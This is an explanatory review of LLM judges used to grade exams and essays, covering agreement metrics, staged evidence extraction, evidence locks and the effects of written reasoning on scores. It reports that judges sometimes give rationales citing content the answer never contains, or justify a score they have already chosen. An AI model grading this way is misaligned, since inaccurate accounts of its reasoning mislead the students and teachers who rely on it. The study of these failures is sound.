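# Multi-stage prompting for LLM evaluation: how intermediate extraction steps affect reliability

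## How language models grade text and how their grading is checked

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to write text in response to instructions, called a prompt. An LLM prompted to grade or compare other texts is called an LLM judge. Researchers have tried LLM judges on school essays and exam answers, and AI developers use them to score the output of other language models because human graders are slow and expensive. In the simplest design, the judge gives a score immediately. In other designs, it first completes an intermediate step, such as copying out the passages relevant to each criterion, which is meant to make the grade more reliable. Whether the extra step is worthwhile depends on what goes wrong without it and on what "reliable" means for a grader.

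### What a judge receives and returns

An LLM judge receives the task (such as an exam question), the text to grade and usually a rubric, which lists the criteria and score levels the grader must apply. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) sorts judges by how many texts they grade at once. In pointwise grading, the judge gives one text a score or a pass or fail. In pairwise grading, it picks the better of two texts. Pairwise verdicts can depend on which text comes first, so researchers often run each pair in both orders and count a tie if the verdict changes. Exams need pointwise grading because a pairwise verdict doesn't show whether either text is good.

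Some judges also get a reference answer to compare with. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had experts mark 1,200 model-written answers, mostly to business and finance questions, and then had five judges grade the same answers. Without a correct reference, the judges agreed well with the experts only on questions they could answer themselves. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, could judge better with an expert's reference than the much larger GPT-4o could without one. But the reference has to be correct. In the mathematics and reasoning part of MT-Bench, a widely used set of test questions for chatbots, 15 of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written were wrong or badly reasoned.

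### One answer, graded in a single step

Suppose a science test asks why a puddle dries faster on a windy day. The rubric gives one point for naming evaporation, one for saying that wind carries off the damp air above the water, and one for saying that damp air slows evaporation. A student writes: "The puddle dries because the water evaporates. Wind blows away the damp air above it." A careful teacher gives 2 points out of 3, because the student never says that damp air slows evaporation.

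In single-step grading, one prompt contains the question, the rubric and the answer, and the judge model replies with a score. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, used a typical prompt of this kind to grade student essays. They told the model that it was an expert essay rater, gave it a six-level rubric, and asked for a whole number from 1 to 6 followed by a one-sentence rationale. Because the number comes first, the rationale explains a score that the model has already given.

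Grading the puddle answer can go wrong in several ways. The judge may overlook a criterion. If it returns 3 points with the comment "correctly explains evaporation and the effect of wind", the reply doesn't show whether the judge considered the third criterion.

The score may also follow length or style, as when a classmate makes the same two points in eighty polished words and gets 3. Studies from 2023 found that LLM judges tended to favour longer answers, but newer results are mixed. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports almost no such preference in any of 21 judges on MT-Bench, with GPT-4o-mini showing the largest. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with padded versions and found that the preference depended on the model family. Llama favoured the padded version, Claude favoured the shorter one, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. In Rangel and Davalos's data on school essays,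 human scores rose steeply with length and the judges' scores rose much less, so the median model scored the shortest fifth of essays about half a point above the human scores and the longest fifth 0.78 points below them. The judges may not be at fault here, since human raters may reward length more than the rubric warrants.

Finally, the explanation may cite something the answer does not say. For example, the judge may award the third point because "the student notes that dry air takes up water faster" when the student wrote no such thing. Anyone who does not reread the answer will believe the comment. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) proposes a prompt that forbids the judge to infer reasoning that is absent from the answer, and a checklist for the instructor to confirm that the rationale cites reasoning the student actually gave.

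### Accuracy, consistency and auditability

Reliability covers at least three properties, and an intermediate step could improve one without helping the others, or while making them worse. Accuracy is how closely the judge's scores match a reference, usually the scores of trained human graders. Consistency is how closely the judge's scores match each other across repeated runs or after changes that should not matter, such as a reworded instruction. Auditability is how far another person or program can check why the judge gave a score. If the judge quotes the answer instead of giving only a bare "3", even simple code can look up the quotation. *SoK* (2026), on the grading of legal exams, proposes a judge of this kind, in which code checks the quotations and adds up the points, and the system logs every grade.

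A judge can be perfectly consistent and still wrong. If it overlooks the third criterion every time, it gives the puddle answer 3 points on every run. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports something close to this in two small, older judges. Llama-3-8B scored 300 short answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100 and gave 97.3% of them the same score all three times. Yet its scores correlated at only 0.275 with the average of nine human annotators, and were 23 points higher on average. Disagreement among the annotators can hardly explain the low correlation, since their scores correlated with one another at 0.967 on average. Qwen2.5-7B agreed slightly better with the annotators, at a correlation of 0.340, and gave 92.3% of answers the same score all three times.

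A related problem is that newer judges can agree with one another and all be wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and a classifier called Jev with human ratings. On all seven sets of texts with graded levels, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. For one set of essays by language learners, 36% of the human ratings were at the top two levels, while no judge put more than about 4% there. The pattern persisted with more reasoning effort and with each vendor's more expensive model. Comparing one model's ratings with another's is therefore a weak test of accuracy.

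### Measuring agreement: kappa and quadratic weighted kappa

The table below gives invented scores for ten answers to the puddle question.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Judge | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The two graders give the same score to seven answers, so raw agreement is 0.70. Some of that would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

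$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each grader kept their own totals of 0s, 1s, 2s and 3s but assigned the scores to answers at random. The human gave two 0s, three 1s, three 2s and two 3s, and the judge gave one 0, three 1s, five 2s and one 3. The chance of a match is therefore 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.28, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28) = 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and negative values mean less than chance.

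Plain kappa treats every miss alike, although giving a 2 for a 3 is a smaller mistake than giving a 0. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), the most common measure in essay scoring, penalises each miss by the square of its size:

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}, \quad \text{where } D_o = \sum_{h,m} \left(\frac{h-m}{K-1}\right)^2 n_{hm} \ \text{ and } \ D_e = \sum_{h,m} \left(\frac{h-m}{K-1}\right)^2 e_{hm}$$

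$D_o$ is the total penalty for the misses that occurred, and $D_e$ is the total expected by chance. $n_{hm}$ is the number of answers the human scored *h* and the judge scored *m*, $e_{hm}$ is the number expected by chance, and *K* is the number of score levels, here four. A miss by one point has a weight of 1/9, by two points 4/9, and by three points 1. The judge missed three times by one point, so $D_o$ is 3/9, or 0.33. Each expected count is the human's total for one score times the judge's total for another, divided by ten. For instance, the expected count for a human score of 0 and a judge score of 2 is 2 × 5 / 10 = 1. Multiplying each of the sixteen expected counts by its weight and adding the results gives a $D_e$ of 17/9, or 1.89. QWK is then 1 − 0.33/1.89 = 0.82.

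If the judge had given answer 2 a score of 3 instead of 1, raw agreement would still be 0.70 and kappa would barely change, at 0.59. But QWK would fall to 0.42, half its earlier value, because of one large error in ten answers.

Many studies instead report correlation, which doesn't measure agreement. A judge that scored every answer one point below the human's score would correlate perfectly with the human but never agree. Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, describe a hypothetical judge that is always slightly too harsh, with a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. The customary minimum for automated scoring in real use is a QWK of 0.70, according to *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026).

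### When most scores are the same

Raw agreement misleads most when one score dominates. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) describes a judge that assessed whether responses from newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, contained a faithful description. It matched the human label on 102 of 105 responses (97%) by calling every response faithful, including the three that the authors had found inaccurate. Kappa is zero in this case, because a judge that always gives the same verdict agrees with people no more often than chance predicts.

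The same effect appears in a milder form on longer scales. Rangel and Davalos found that their 18 open-weight judges (models that anyone can download) came within one point of the human score on 82% to 95% of essays. But 85% of the essays had human scores of 2, 3 or 4, so a judge that gave every essay a 3 would have come within one point on 85% of them. The judges' own scores were between 2 and 4 in 97% of cases. Of the essays that people scored 5 or 6, the median model gave the matching score to only 3%.

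Kappa has its own weakness on lopsided data, where a few rare cases largely determine its value. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* illustrates this with two examiners who agreed on 53 of 60 eyes. Kappa was 0.18 when nearly all their shared verdicts were "yes", and 0.77 when the same 53 agreements were split about evenly between "yes" and "no". A low kappa on such data may mean a poor judge or too few hard cases, and readers need the table of scores to tell which.

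### How well current judges agree with people

How well a model's grades match people's depends heavily on the task. When there is a right answer to check against, good judges come close to people. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol sorted answers into three grades of correctness and reached kappas of 0.82 to 0.88 with human annotators. Han and colleagues had 54 judges compare answers with a reference. People agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.80, and 27 of the judges agreed with people about that well or better. Open exam questions are harder for judges. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), which uses Brazilian university entrance exams, a judge called Sabiá reached 0.64 and 0.69 with two human reviewers, who reached 0.82 with each other. When it erred, it was usually too lenient.

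Agreement on essay scores varies far more. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, collected 65 studies, most of them of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and found QWK values from 0.00 to 0.97. In Rangel and Davalos's test, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, reached 0.60 on 1,000 essays, well below the 0.745 between human raters. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748, but on only 50 essays, with a 95% interval from 0.59 to 0.85. The comparison included no GPT-6 or Gemini 4 model. Intervals can be this wide when a study uses only 50 essays, so an apparent gain of a few hundredths from a new prompt may be due to chance.

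An average can also hide low agreement on individual criteria. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), the majority vote of Gemini, Qwen and Kimi had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, but kappa for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97.

### Why human disagreement sets a limit

All of these figures use human scores as the standard, but human graders disagree. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners marked 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. On three contested answers, one examiner gave marks between 1 and 2, while nearly every LLM judge, from small open models to GPT-5.5 Pro, agreed with the other two. If that examiner had supplied the reference scores, the same judges would have looked much less accurate.

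A judge can also agree with human raters without grading well. Rangel and Davalos predicted essay scores from word count alone, using 100 human-scored essays to set the boundaries between levels. These predictions had a QWK of 0.69, higher than that of any of the 18 open-weight judges. Once a judge agrees with raters as well as they agree with each other, higher agreement may only mean that it reproduces their habits more closely.

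Combining several people's ratings helps when checking a model judge, but it can make the judge look more reliable than a person. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, reanalysed ratings of 400 commit messages, the short notes in which programmers describe a change to their code. Six people had rated each message from 0 to 4. On how well a message explained the reason for a change, their ratings differed by two points or more for half the messages. On these disputed messages, GPT-4 agreed with the median human rating at 0.63, on another chance-corrected scale, while the humans agreed with one another at only 0.40. This comparison favoured GPT-4, because a median smooths out individual quirks and only GPT-4 was compared with one. When He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other five, the human figure rose to 0.57, and the remaining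 difference was not statistically significant.

Disagreement among people does not fully explain the models' low scores. Over all 400 messages, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.45 and 0.54 when judging how well a message described the change, while a person measured the same way scored 0.65. Even on the 34 messages that all six people rated identically, the three models scored only 0.74 to 0.81.

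## What an intermediate step is and how a staged grader is built

An intermediate step is an output that the judge must produce before the score and that a person or program can inspect separately. Staged grading means grading with a defined intermediate step. A rationale written after the score doesn't qualify as an intermediate step. Neither does extra material in the prompt, such as the rubric or the few examples with known verdicts described in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), because it changes what the judge reads but not what it has to write. Many current models also reason privately before they reply, but the prompt writer doesn't define that reasoning and often doesn't see all of it.

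### A science answer to grade

A question from Connecticut's tenth-grade science test shows how the designs differ. It appears in *CAPT Science 2011 Administration Released Items and Scored Student Responses* (2011), a booklet that prints the rubric and explains the scores of real answers. In the question, a student hangs weights from four types of plastic and measures how far each stretches in two trials. Plastic B stretches most, by 22 and 23 mm, and plastic A least, by 10 and 12 mm. Test-takers must draw a conclusion from the data and describe two ways to improve the experiment.

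An answer with a valid conclusion and two valid improvements earns 3 points. Any two of these elements earn 2 points, and any one earns 1. *AutoSCORE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses a rubric with nearly the same wording to explain its own staged grader.

Suppose a student writes, "Plastic B stretched the most. They should do a third trial. It never says how much weight they hung on each piece, so they should use the same weight every time." This answer deserves 3 points because, according to the booklet, more trials and a stated, equal weight both count as improvements.

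### Four kinds of intermediate step

The table shows what a judge might write about this answer before scoring it.

| Kind of step | Example |
|---|---|
| Free reasoning | "The student reads the data correctly and sees that two trials are too few. The remark about the weights is sound too." |
| Answers to smaller questions | Is there a valid conclusion? Yes. Is there a valid improvement? Yes. Is there a second one? Yes. |
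| Extracted evidence | "Plastic B stretched the most"; "They should do a third trial"; "they should use the same weight every time" |
| Structured record | Valid conclusion: true. Number of valid improvements: 2. |

In free reasoning, the judge chooses what to discuss, so it can skip a criterion without the omission being obvious. A fixed list of smaller questions makes the judge address each criterion, but a bare "yes" doesn't show which words in the answer support it. Extracted evidence identifies those words. A structured record stores the results in named fields that code can read. The fields may hold flags (true or false), counts or text spans, which are passages copied from the answer.

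Many graders combine these kinds. According to *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), the judge commonly takes one criterion at a time and writes a critique followed by a true-or-false verdict. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, by Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), the judge works through a checklist, marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and cites evidence from the text. A program then checks the citations where the type of criterion allows it.

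### Extraction and scoring as two functions

Let $R$ be the student's answer and $X$ the task materials, including the question, the data and the rubric. Single-step grading is one function, $\text{score} = h(X, R)$. Staged grading first produces an intermediate output $Z$:

$$Z = f(X, R)$$

The scoring step then takes one of two forms:

$$\text{score} = g(Z, X, R) \quad \text{or} \quad \text{score} = g(Z, X)$$

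The scoring step still receives the student's answer in the form on the left, but receives only the extraction step's output in the form on the right.

For the plastics question, an extraction prompt could read:

> Below are a science question, its data table and a student's answer. A good answer contains a valid conclusion and two improvements to the experiment. Copy the exact words that express each element. Accept an improvement only if it is specific and would make the results more trustworthy. If an element is missing, leave its field empty. Do not give a score.

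The judge would return a record in JSON, a plain-text format that both people and programs can read:

```json
{
  "valid_conclusion": true,
  "conclusion_quote": "Plastic B stretched the most.",
  "improvement_count": 2,
  "improvement_quotes": [
    "They should do a third trial.",
    "they should use the same weight every time"
  ]
}
```

The scoring prompt could then be short:

> Below are a science question, its rubric and a record of the elements found in a student's answer. Apply the rubric to the record and reply with a whole number from 0 to 3.

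This prompt implements $g(Z, X)$. To turn it into $g(Z, X, R)$, the designer adds the student's answer and an instruction such as "If the record omits or misstates something, go by the answer." Wang and colleagues chose the second form so that the scoring step could correct mistakes in the record.

With a rubric this simple, the scoring step doesn't need a language model. If $c$ is 1 for a valid conclusion and 0 otherwise, and $n$ is the number of valid improvements, the score is $c + \min(n, 2)$. Code can compute this identically every time, which leaves extraction as the only source of error. Rubrics based on an overall impression have no such formula, so scoring requires weighing the evidence.

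Under the form $g(Z, X)$, two answers with the same record get the same score, apart from random variation in the scoring model. If the record contains only a flag and a count, length and polish can't raise the score. Including quotations weakens this protection because they carry some of the student's style into the scoring step, and showing the scoring model the whole answer removes the protection.

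### One reply, one conversation or separate calls

The cheapest design to run asks for the evidence and the score in one reply, with the evidence fields first. A language model generates its reply in order, and each part can depend only on the prompt and the parts before it, so the score can draw on the quoted evidence only if that evidence precedes it. Hong and colleagues collect the checklist decisions, the evidence and the signs of uncertainty in a single structured reply, then compute raw scores from the decisions.

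The order of fields in a reply is less informative when the model reasons before replying. Singh (2026) points out in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* that the visible order doesn't show when such a model reached its decision. It may have chosen a score before writing the first quotation.

Another design splits the work over two turns of one conversation. In *Unleashing Large Language Models' Proficiency in Zero-shot Essay Scoring*, Lee, Cai and colleagues (2024) have the judge quote and discuss relevant passages in the first turn and give a score in the second, with a separate conversation for each trait, such as organisation. The essay stays in the conversation, so the scoring step has the form $g(Z, X, R)$. The break between turns is still useful because a program can check the quotations and ask for corrections before the judge gives a score.

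Separate calls give the designer the most control. The model carries nothing over from one call to the next unless the program passes it on, so the designer can withhold the student's answer from the scoring step. The two calls can also use different models. The disadvantage is that separate calls use more tokens (word fragments). In Singh's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 1,864 tokens on average when it gave evidence and a verdict in one reply, and 4,183 when it used two calls.

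A designer must also decide how many criteria to put in each call. Rao and Callison-Burch mainly used one call per criterion to avoid the halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the marks on others. This multiplies the number of requests but increases the cost by much less. When they gave GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a whole rubric in each call, individual figures changed, but the study's main conclusions held.

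*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives another reason for separate calls: a judge with several criteria has to make several decisions about the same long text. But on research tasks carried out by AI agents, combining criteria changed accuracy only slightly, and not always for the worse. The paper still recommends small batches or single criteria when the budget allows. For a short answer like the one about plastics, the benefit of three separate extraction calls may be too small to notice.

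### Locking the evidence

An evidence lock is a rule against changing or adding to the extracted evidence once scoring begins. It is meant to stop a judge from choosing a score and then adjusting the evidence to fit. In a single prompt, the rule is only an instruction. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) proposes a method for comparing summaries called Proof-Before-Preference. Its published prompt instructs the judge to score only from the locked notes, but also contains the document and both summaries, so the judge can still use them.

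Separate calls can enforce the rule. In Singh's design for comparing two answers, one call records strengths, errors and evidence without naming a winner. The program saves the record with a hash, a short code that would no longer match if someone altered the text. Another call then receives only the saved record and chooses an answer or declares a tie. This is stricter than $g(Z, X)$, because the final call doesn't receive the original question either.

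Singh tested this on 1,500 pairs of answers with known human preferences, comparing it with a single reply that contained both evidence and verdict. With the lock, agreement with the human preferences fell from 76.0% to 71.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 75.6% to 70.0% for GPT-5. When separate calls assessed each answer without seeing the other, agreement fell further, to 67.3% for Claude and 69.2% for GPT-5. The single reply with evidence did about as well as ordinary judging, so asking for evidence didn't cause the drop.

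These results count against hiding the source, but they don't show that freezing the evidence is harmful. Singh's lock freezes the record, adds a call and removes the original texts, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these changes. A system could freeze the record and still show the student's answer to the scoring step, which would be $g(Z, X, R)$ with a fixed $Z$. Singh recommends keeping the source available and allowing corrections to an incomplete record. Corrections would break a strict lock, although a program could log them separately and keep the original record. The experiment also covered only pairwise choices and no model newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it is indirect evidence about how current models would grade exam answers.

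Hong and colleagues lock the rubric instead. A model turns it into a detailed checklist once, and the program uses that fixed checklist for every text in the task, so the judge always works from the same version of the criteria. The judge can still choose its evidence to suit a score.

### What missed elements do to the score

A scoring step that sees only the record can't give credit for anything the extraction step missed. Suppose extraction finds each element that is present with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, and never reports an element that is absent. The chance of finding all three elements of a full-mark answer is then

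$$0.9^3 = 0.729$$

So $g(Z, X)$ would give 3 points to only 72.9% of the answers that deserve them. Another 24.3% would get 2 points, and the remaining 2.8% would get 1 or 0. On average, an answer loses 0.1 points for each point it deserves, so the best students lose the most. Longer rubrics make this worse. With ten required elements, extraction would find all of them in only 35% of complete answers.

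The result doesn't depend much on assuming independence. If the three misses always fell on the same answers, perhaps because those answers were badly written throughout, 90% of full-mark answers would keep their score. If no answer had more than one miss, 70% would.

The figure of 0.9 is not unfairly low for the models that researchers have tested on this kind of rubric. Wang and colleagues, who used GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, compared extracted records with human annotations for 258 science answers. The records were right about the conclusion in 89.9% of cases, the exact number of improvements to the experiment's design in 71.7%, and the exact number of improvements to the results' validity in 89.5%. Some of these errors were probably false finds, which raise scores, and newer models may extract more accurately.

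Misses are especially likely when a student gives an unexpected but valid answer. The Connecticut booklet accepts the answer that errors in the procedure prevent any reasonable conclusion from the data. If a student writes "you can't tell, because the pieces might not have started at the same length", an extraction step designed to find a claim about which plastic stretched most may record that the student gave no conclusion. A scoring step that receives only this record will withhold the point.

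Singh's experiment shows signs of such losses. In 72.1% of cases with a single reply, Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanation included the criterion that had decided the human preference, compared with 65.2% under the evidence lock. Another model made these classifications, so they are weaker evidence than human ratings would be.

If the scoring step can read the student's answer, it can restore lost points. If it recovers half of the missed elements, each element counts with a probability of 0.95, and 85.7% of full-mark answers get 3 points. But the judge could also ignore the record, reread the answer and give the score it would have given in a single step, influenced by length and style as before. The record would still look convincing, and a teacher who checked its quotations would not learn how the judge reached the score.

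A system could reduce this problem by computing both $g(Z, X)$ and $g(Z, X, R)$ and sending a person the answers where the two scores differ. This requires an extra scoring call and can't catch errors that both scores share.

### Why extraction should help, and why it may not

Researchers expect extraction to help partly because it should make the judge consider every criterion. Wang and colleagues argue that a model given the rubric, question and answer together and asked for only a score may overlook some criteria and give others too much weight. A record with a field for each criterion requires an entry for each, but a model can fill in a field without searching the answer carefully. If it misses "They should do a third trial", it will record one improvement instead of two. A teacher who sees a count of one can look for a second improvement, so the error is easier to find, but the score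 is no more accurate unless someone checks.

Extraction should also divide one hard task into easier ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model may be overloaded when it has to analyse every dimension of an essay in one response. In the plastics question, though, nearly all of the difficulty lies in the extraction. The examiners gave credit for "by doing more trials" but not for a suggestion to explain the procedure more thoroughly, which they found too vague. They also rejected as irrelevant one student's proposals to name the type of plastic and give the height of the table. The model has to make all of these decisions during extraction, and only the addition is left for afterwards.

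For other criteria, evidence is hard to extract at all. For example, no single quotation shows that an essay's paragraphs are badly ordered. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that criteria that concern a text as a whole, or something it only implies, need better methods of grounding a score in evidence.

Finally, extraction should make the judge less likely to justify an initial judgement. A judge that has already given 3 points tends to produce an explanation that supports that score. Tapwal and colleagues call this rationalisation, and they have the judge collect evidence first so that no stated score can influence what it collects.

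However, a model may lean towards a high or low score before it writes one. It must read the whole answer to extract anything, and fluent or clumsy prose may affect which passages it selects and how it interprets them. The extraction prompt for the plastics question leaves out the score levels and forbids a score, which should make the model less likely to choose evidence to fit a number. But a fluent answer can still lead the model to accept "be more careful when measuring" as a specific improvement, and the record will then contain an accurate quotation in support of a point the student didn't earn.

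## Written reasoning before the score

In free reasoning, which researchers usually call chain-of-thought prompting, the judge discusses the answer in its own words and then gives a score. This is the easiest intermediate step to set up, because one sentence in the prompt is enough to ask for it and the designer doesn't have to define any fields.

Free reasoning is harder to check than an extract, because a program can't look up a loose comment such as "The remark about the weights is sound too" in the student's answer. A teacher can work out what the comment probably refers to, but this takes time and may produce a wrong guess. However, free reasoning can cover things that can't be quoted, such as a missing step in an argument.

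### Why the order matters

A model writes its reply in order, so an explanation can affect the score only if it comes first. But a request for an explanation can affect the score in either order, because the model reads the request before it writes anything. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, tested both orders by having ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) rate news summaries and chatbot replies on four qualities each, such as coherence. For each text, they averaged 20 sampled ratings and compared the result with human ratings. The table shows the correlations, averaged over the four qualities.

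| What the prompt asked for | News summaries | Chatbot replies |
|---|---|---|
| Only a number | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| A rating, in any form | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| A rating, then an explanation | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| An analysis, then a rating | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The explanations in the third row can't have influenced the ratings, yet these ratings matched the human ones better than bare numbers did. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model asked to explain its ratings chooses ones that are easier to justify. The second row points to a simpler cause, the wording of the prompt. When the prompt no longer required a bare number, ChatGPT still mostly replied with just a number, but the correlations rose by about 0.1, which was half or more of the total gain.

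Asking for the analysis before the score gave a higher correlation than asking for an explanation afterwards on seven of the eight qualities, although Chiang and Lee did not consider either order significantly better. Their results are a reason for caution about experiments that only compare scores with and without reasoning, because part of the difference may come from the wording of the request.

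The order of the score and explanation in the reply matters less for models that reason privately first. Even if the prompt puts the score first, the score can depend on all of that reasoning, and the explanation that follows may repeat some of it. Determining whether the stated reasons caused the score requires separate tests.

### G-Eval and its evaluation steps

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) presented an early and influential design in which the model writes its own evaluation steps before scoring. It writes them from a prompt that describes the task and defines one criterion, such as the coherence of a news summary on a scale from 1 to 5. For coherence, the steps were to read the article and identify its main points, check whether the summary presents them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score. The program then adds the steps, the article and the summary to the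 prompt, and the model fills in a form that allows only scores.

The model writes the steps before it receives any summary, and the steps are the same for every summary. They are therefore extra instructions, not reasoning about the text being graded, although Liu and colleagues call them a chain of thought.

The final score is an average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability that the model gives to each:

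$$\text{score} = \sum_{i} p(s_i)\, s_i$$

If the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a rating of 3 and 0.4 to a rating of 4, the score is 3.4. This distinguishes between summaries that would otherwise tie at 3. GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them from 20 sampled ratings.

The evaluation steps contributed little. With GPT-4, the average rank correlation with human ratings of summaries was 0.514 with the steps and 0.500 without them. When Chiang and Lee repeated the comparison with GPT-3.5, the steps helped on three of the four summary qualities and hurt on fluency. For chatbot replies, the steps made no significant difference on three of the four qualities and clearly lowered the correlation on whether the reply was based on the facts provided. Chiang and Lee noted that the generated steps often just paraphrased the criteria.

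*Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (2023) found the same average correlation, 0.523, with and without such steps, in prompts whose criteria had already been refined. The paper's explanation is that judging the quality of a text, unlike solving a math problem, isn't a strict chain of reasoning, so the steps only clarify a rubric that is already clear. They might help more when the rubric is vague.

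### What reasoning does to the spread of scores

G-Eval's weighted average is useful only if the model spreads its probability over several scores. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that written reasoning narrows this spread.

Suppose a judge grades two answers on a scale from 1 to 9. For answer A, it assigns a probability of 0.40 to a score of 6, 0.35 to 7 and 0.25 to 8. For answer B, it assigns 0.50 to 6, 0.30 to 5 and 0.20 to 4. The answers tie on the most probable score, which is 6 for both, but A is clearly ahead on the weighted average, 6.85 to 5.30. If the judge first writes "a good answer with a few gaps" about each of them, it may then assign nearly all the probability to 6 both times, and the difference between the averages disappears.

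Wang, Zhang and Choi tested GPT-4o and three small models on pairs of responses with known human preferences. In one setting, the judge scored each response separately on this nine-point scale, either directly or after writing a brief explanation. A pair counted as correct if the preferred response got the higher score, and as half correct if the scores tied. The table shows the percentage correct on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 such pairs.

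| Judge | Most probable score, with reasoning | Most probable score, without | Weighted average, with reasoning | Weighted average, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |

Reasoning lowered the small models' accuracy by 7 to 11 points when the score was a weighted average, and by about 2 points when it was the most probable number. It made little difference to GPT-4o's accuracy with either method. With reasoning, the typical standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores fell from about 0.8 to 0.3 points on the nine-point scale, and Llama's fell from 0.8 to 0.5. Wang, Zhang and Choi attribute the small models' loss of accuracy to this narrowing, which happens because a model that has written out one interpretation of the response then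 scores it as if no other were plausible.

Reasoning helped more when the judge had to pick the better of two responses without scoring them. On a second set of pairs, from MT-Bench, Prometheus chose correctly 75.4% of the time with reasoning and 33.4% without it, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4o gained only 1.4 points from reasoning on those pairs, and on RewardBench it lost 1.9.

The experiment used only one reasoning prompt per setting and one explanation per judgment. Chiang and Lee, who found that analysis helped, averaged 20 replies, each with its own analysis. Their averages could preserve some of the uncertainty that a single analysis removes. This may partly explain why the two studies disagree, though they also used different models and measures.

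For exam grading, the harm is probably smaller than the weighted averages suggest. A weighted average helps mostly by breaking ties, and an exam with marks from 0 to 3 allows many ties. If the grade has to be a whole number, the columns for the most probable score are a better guide, and in those columns GPT-4o did slightly better with reasoning. A designer who wants an explanation without disturbing the spread of probabilities can record the probabilities first and then let the model continue writing. The model will then justify only the score it chose, not the others it rated as plausible.

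### Removing the explanation

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how removing explanations affected the consistency of 13 judges. For each of 650 questions, every judge compared all 15 pairs of six answers, in both orders. A pair counted as inconsistent if the verdict changed when the answers swapped places. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy set, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers to each question in the hard set, so the differences in quality there were small.

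The standard prompt told the judge to explain before giving a verdict. The alternative prompt forbade any explanation. The table shows the percentage of inconsistent pairs for seven of the judges; lower is better.

| Judge | Easy, with explanation | Easy, without | Hard, with explanation | Hard, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 | 8.2 | 25.0 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.5 | 14.2 | 39.6 | 41.3 |
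| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3 | 15.2 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7 | 12.9 | 46.7 | 34.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4 | 15.2 | 50.2 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2 | 18.0 | 41.3 | 64.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1 | 36.4 | 57.3 | 62.5 |

On the easy set, 10 of the 13 judges became less consistent without explanations, most only slightly. On the hard set, seven became less consistent and six became more consistent, and some of the changes were large. Feng and colleagues conclude that explanations are a useful check when one answer is clearly better. They also conclude that on close calls, weak judges need explanations, while some strong judges do as well or better without them.

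The effect does not divide neatly between weak and strong judges, though. GPT-4o-mini was among the least consistent judges on the hard set, yet it improved by more than eight points without explanations. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model than Qwen3-30B, hardly changed. A designer can't safely predict the effect from a model's general ability and would have to test the particular judge.

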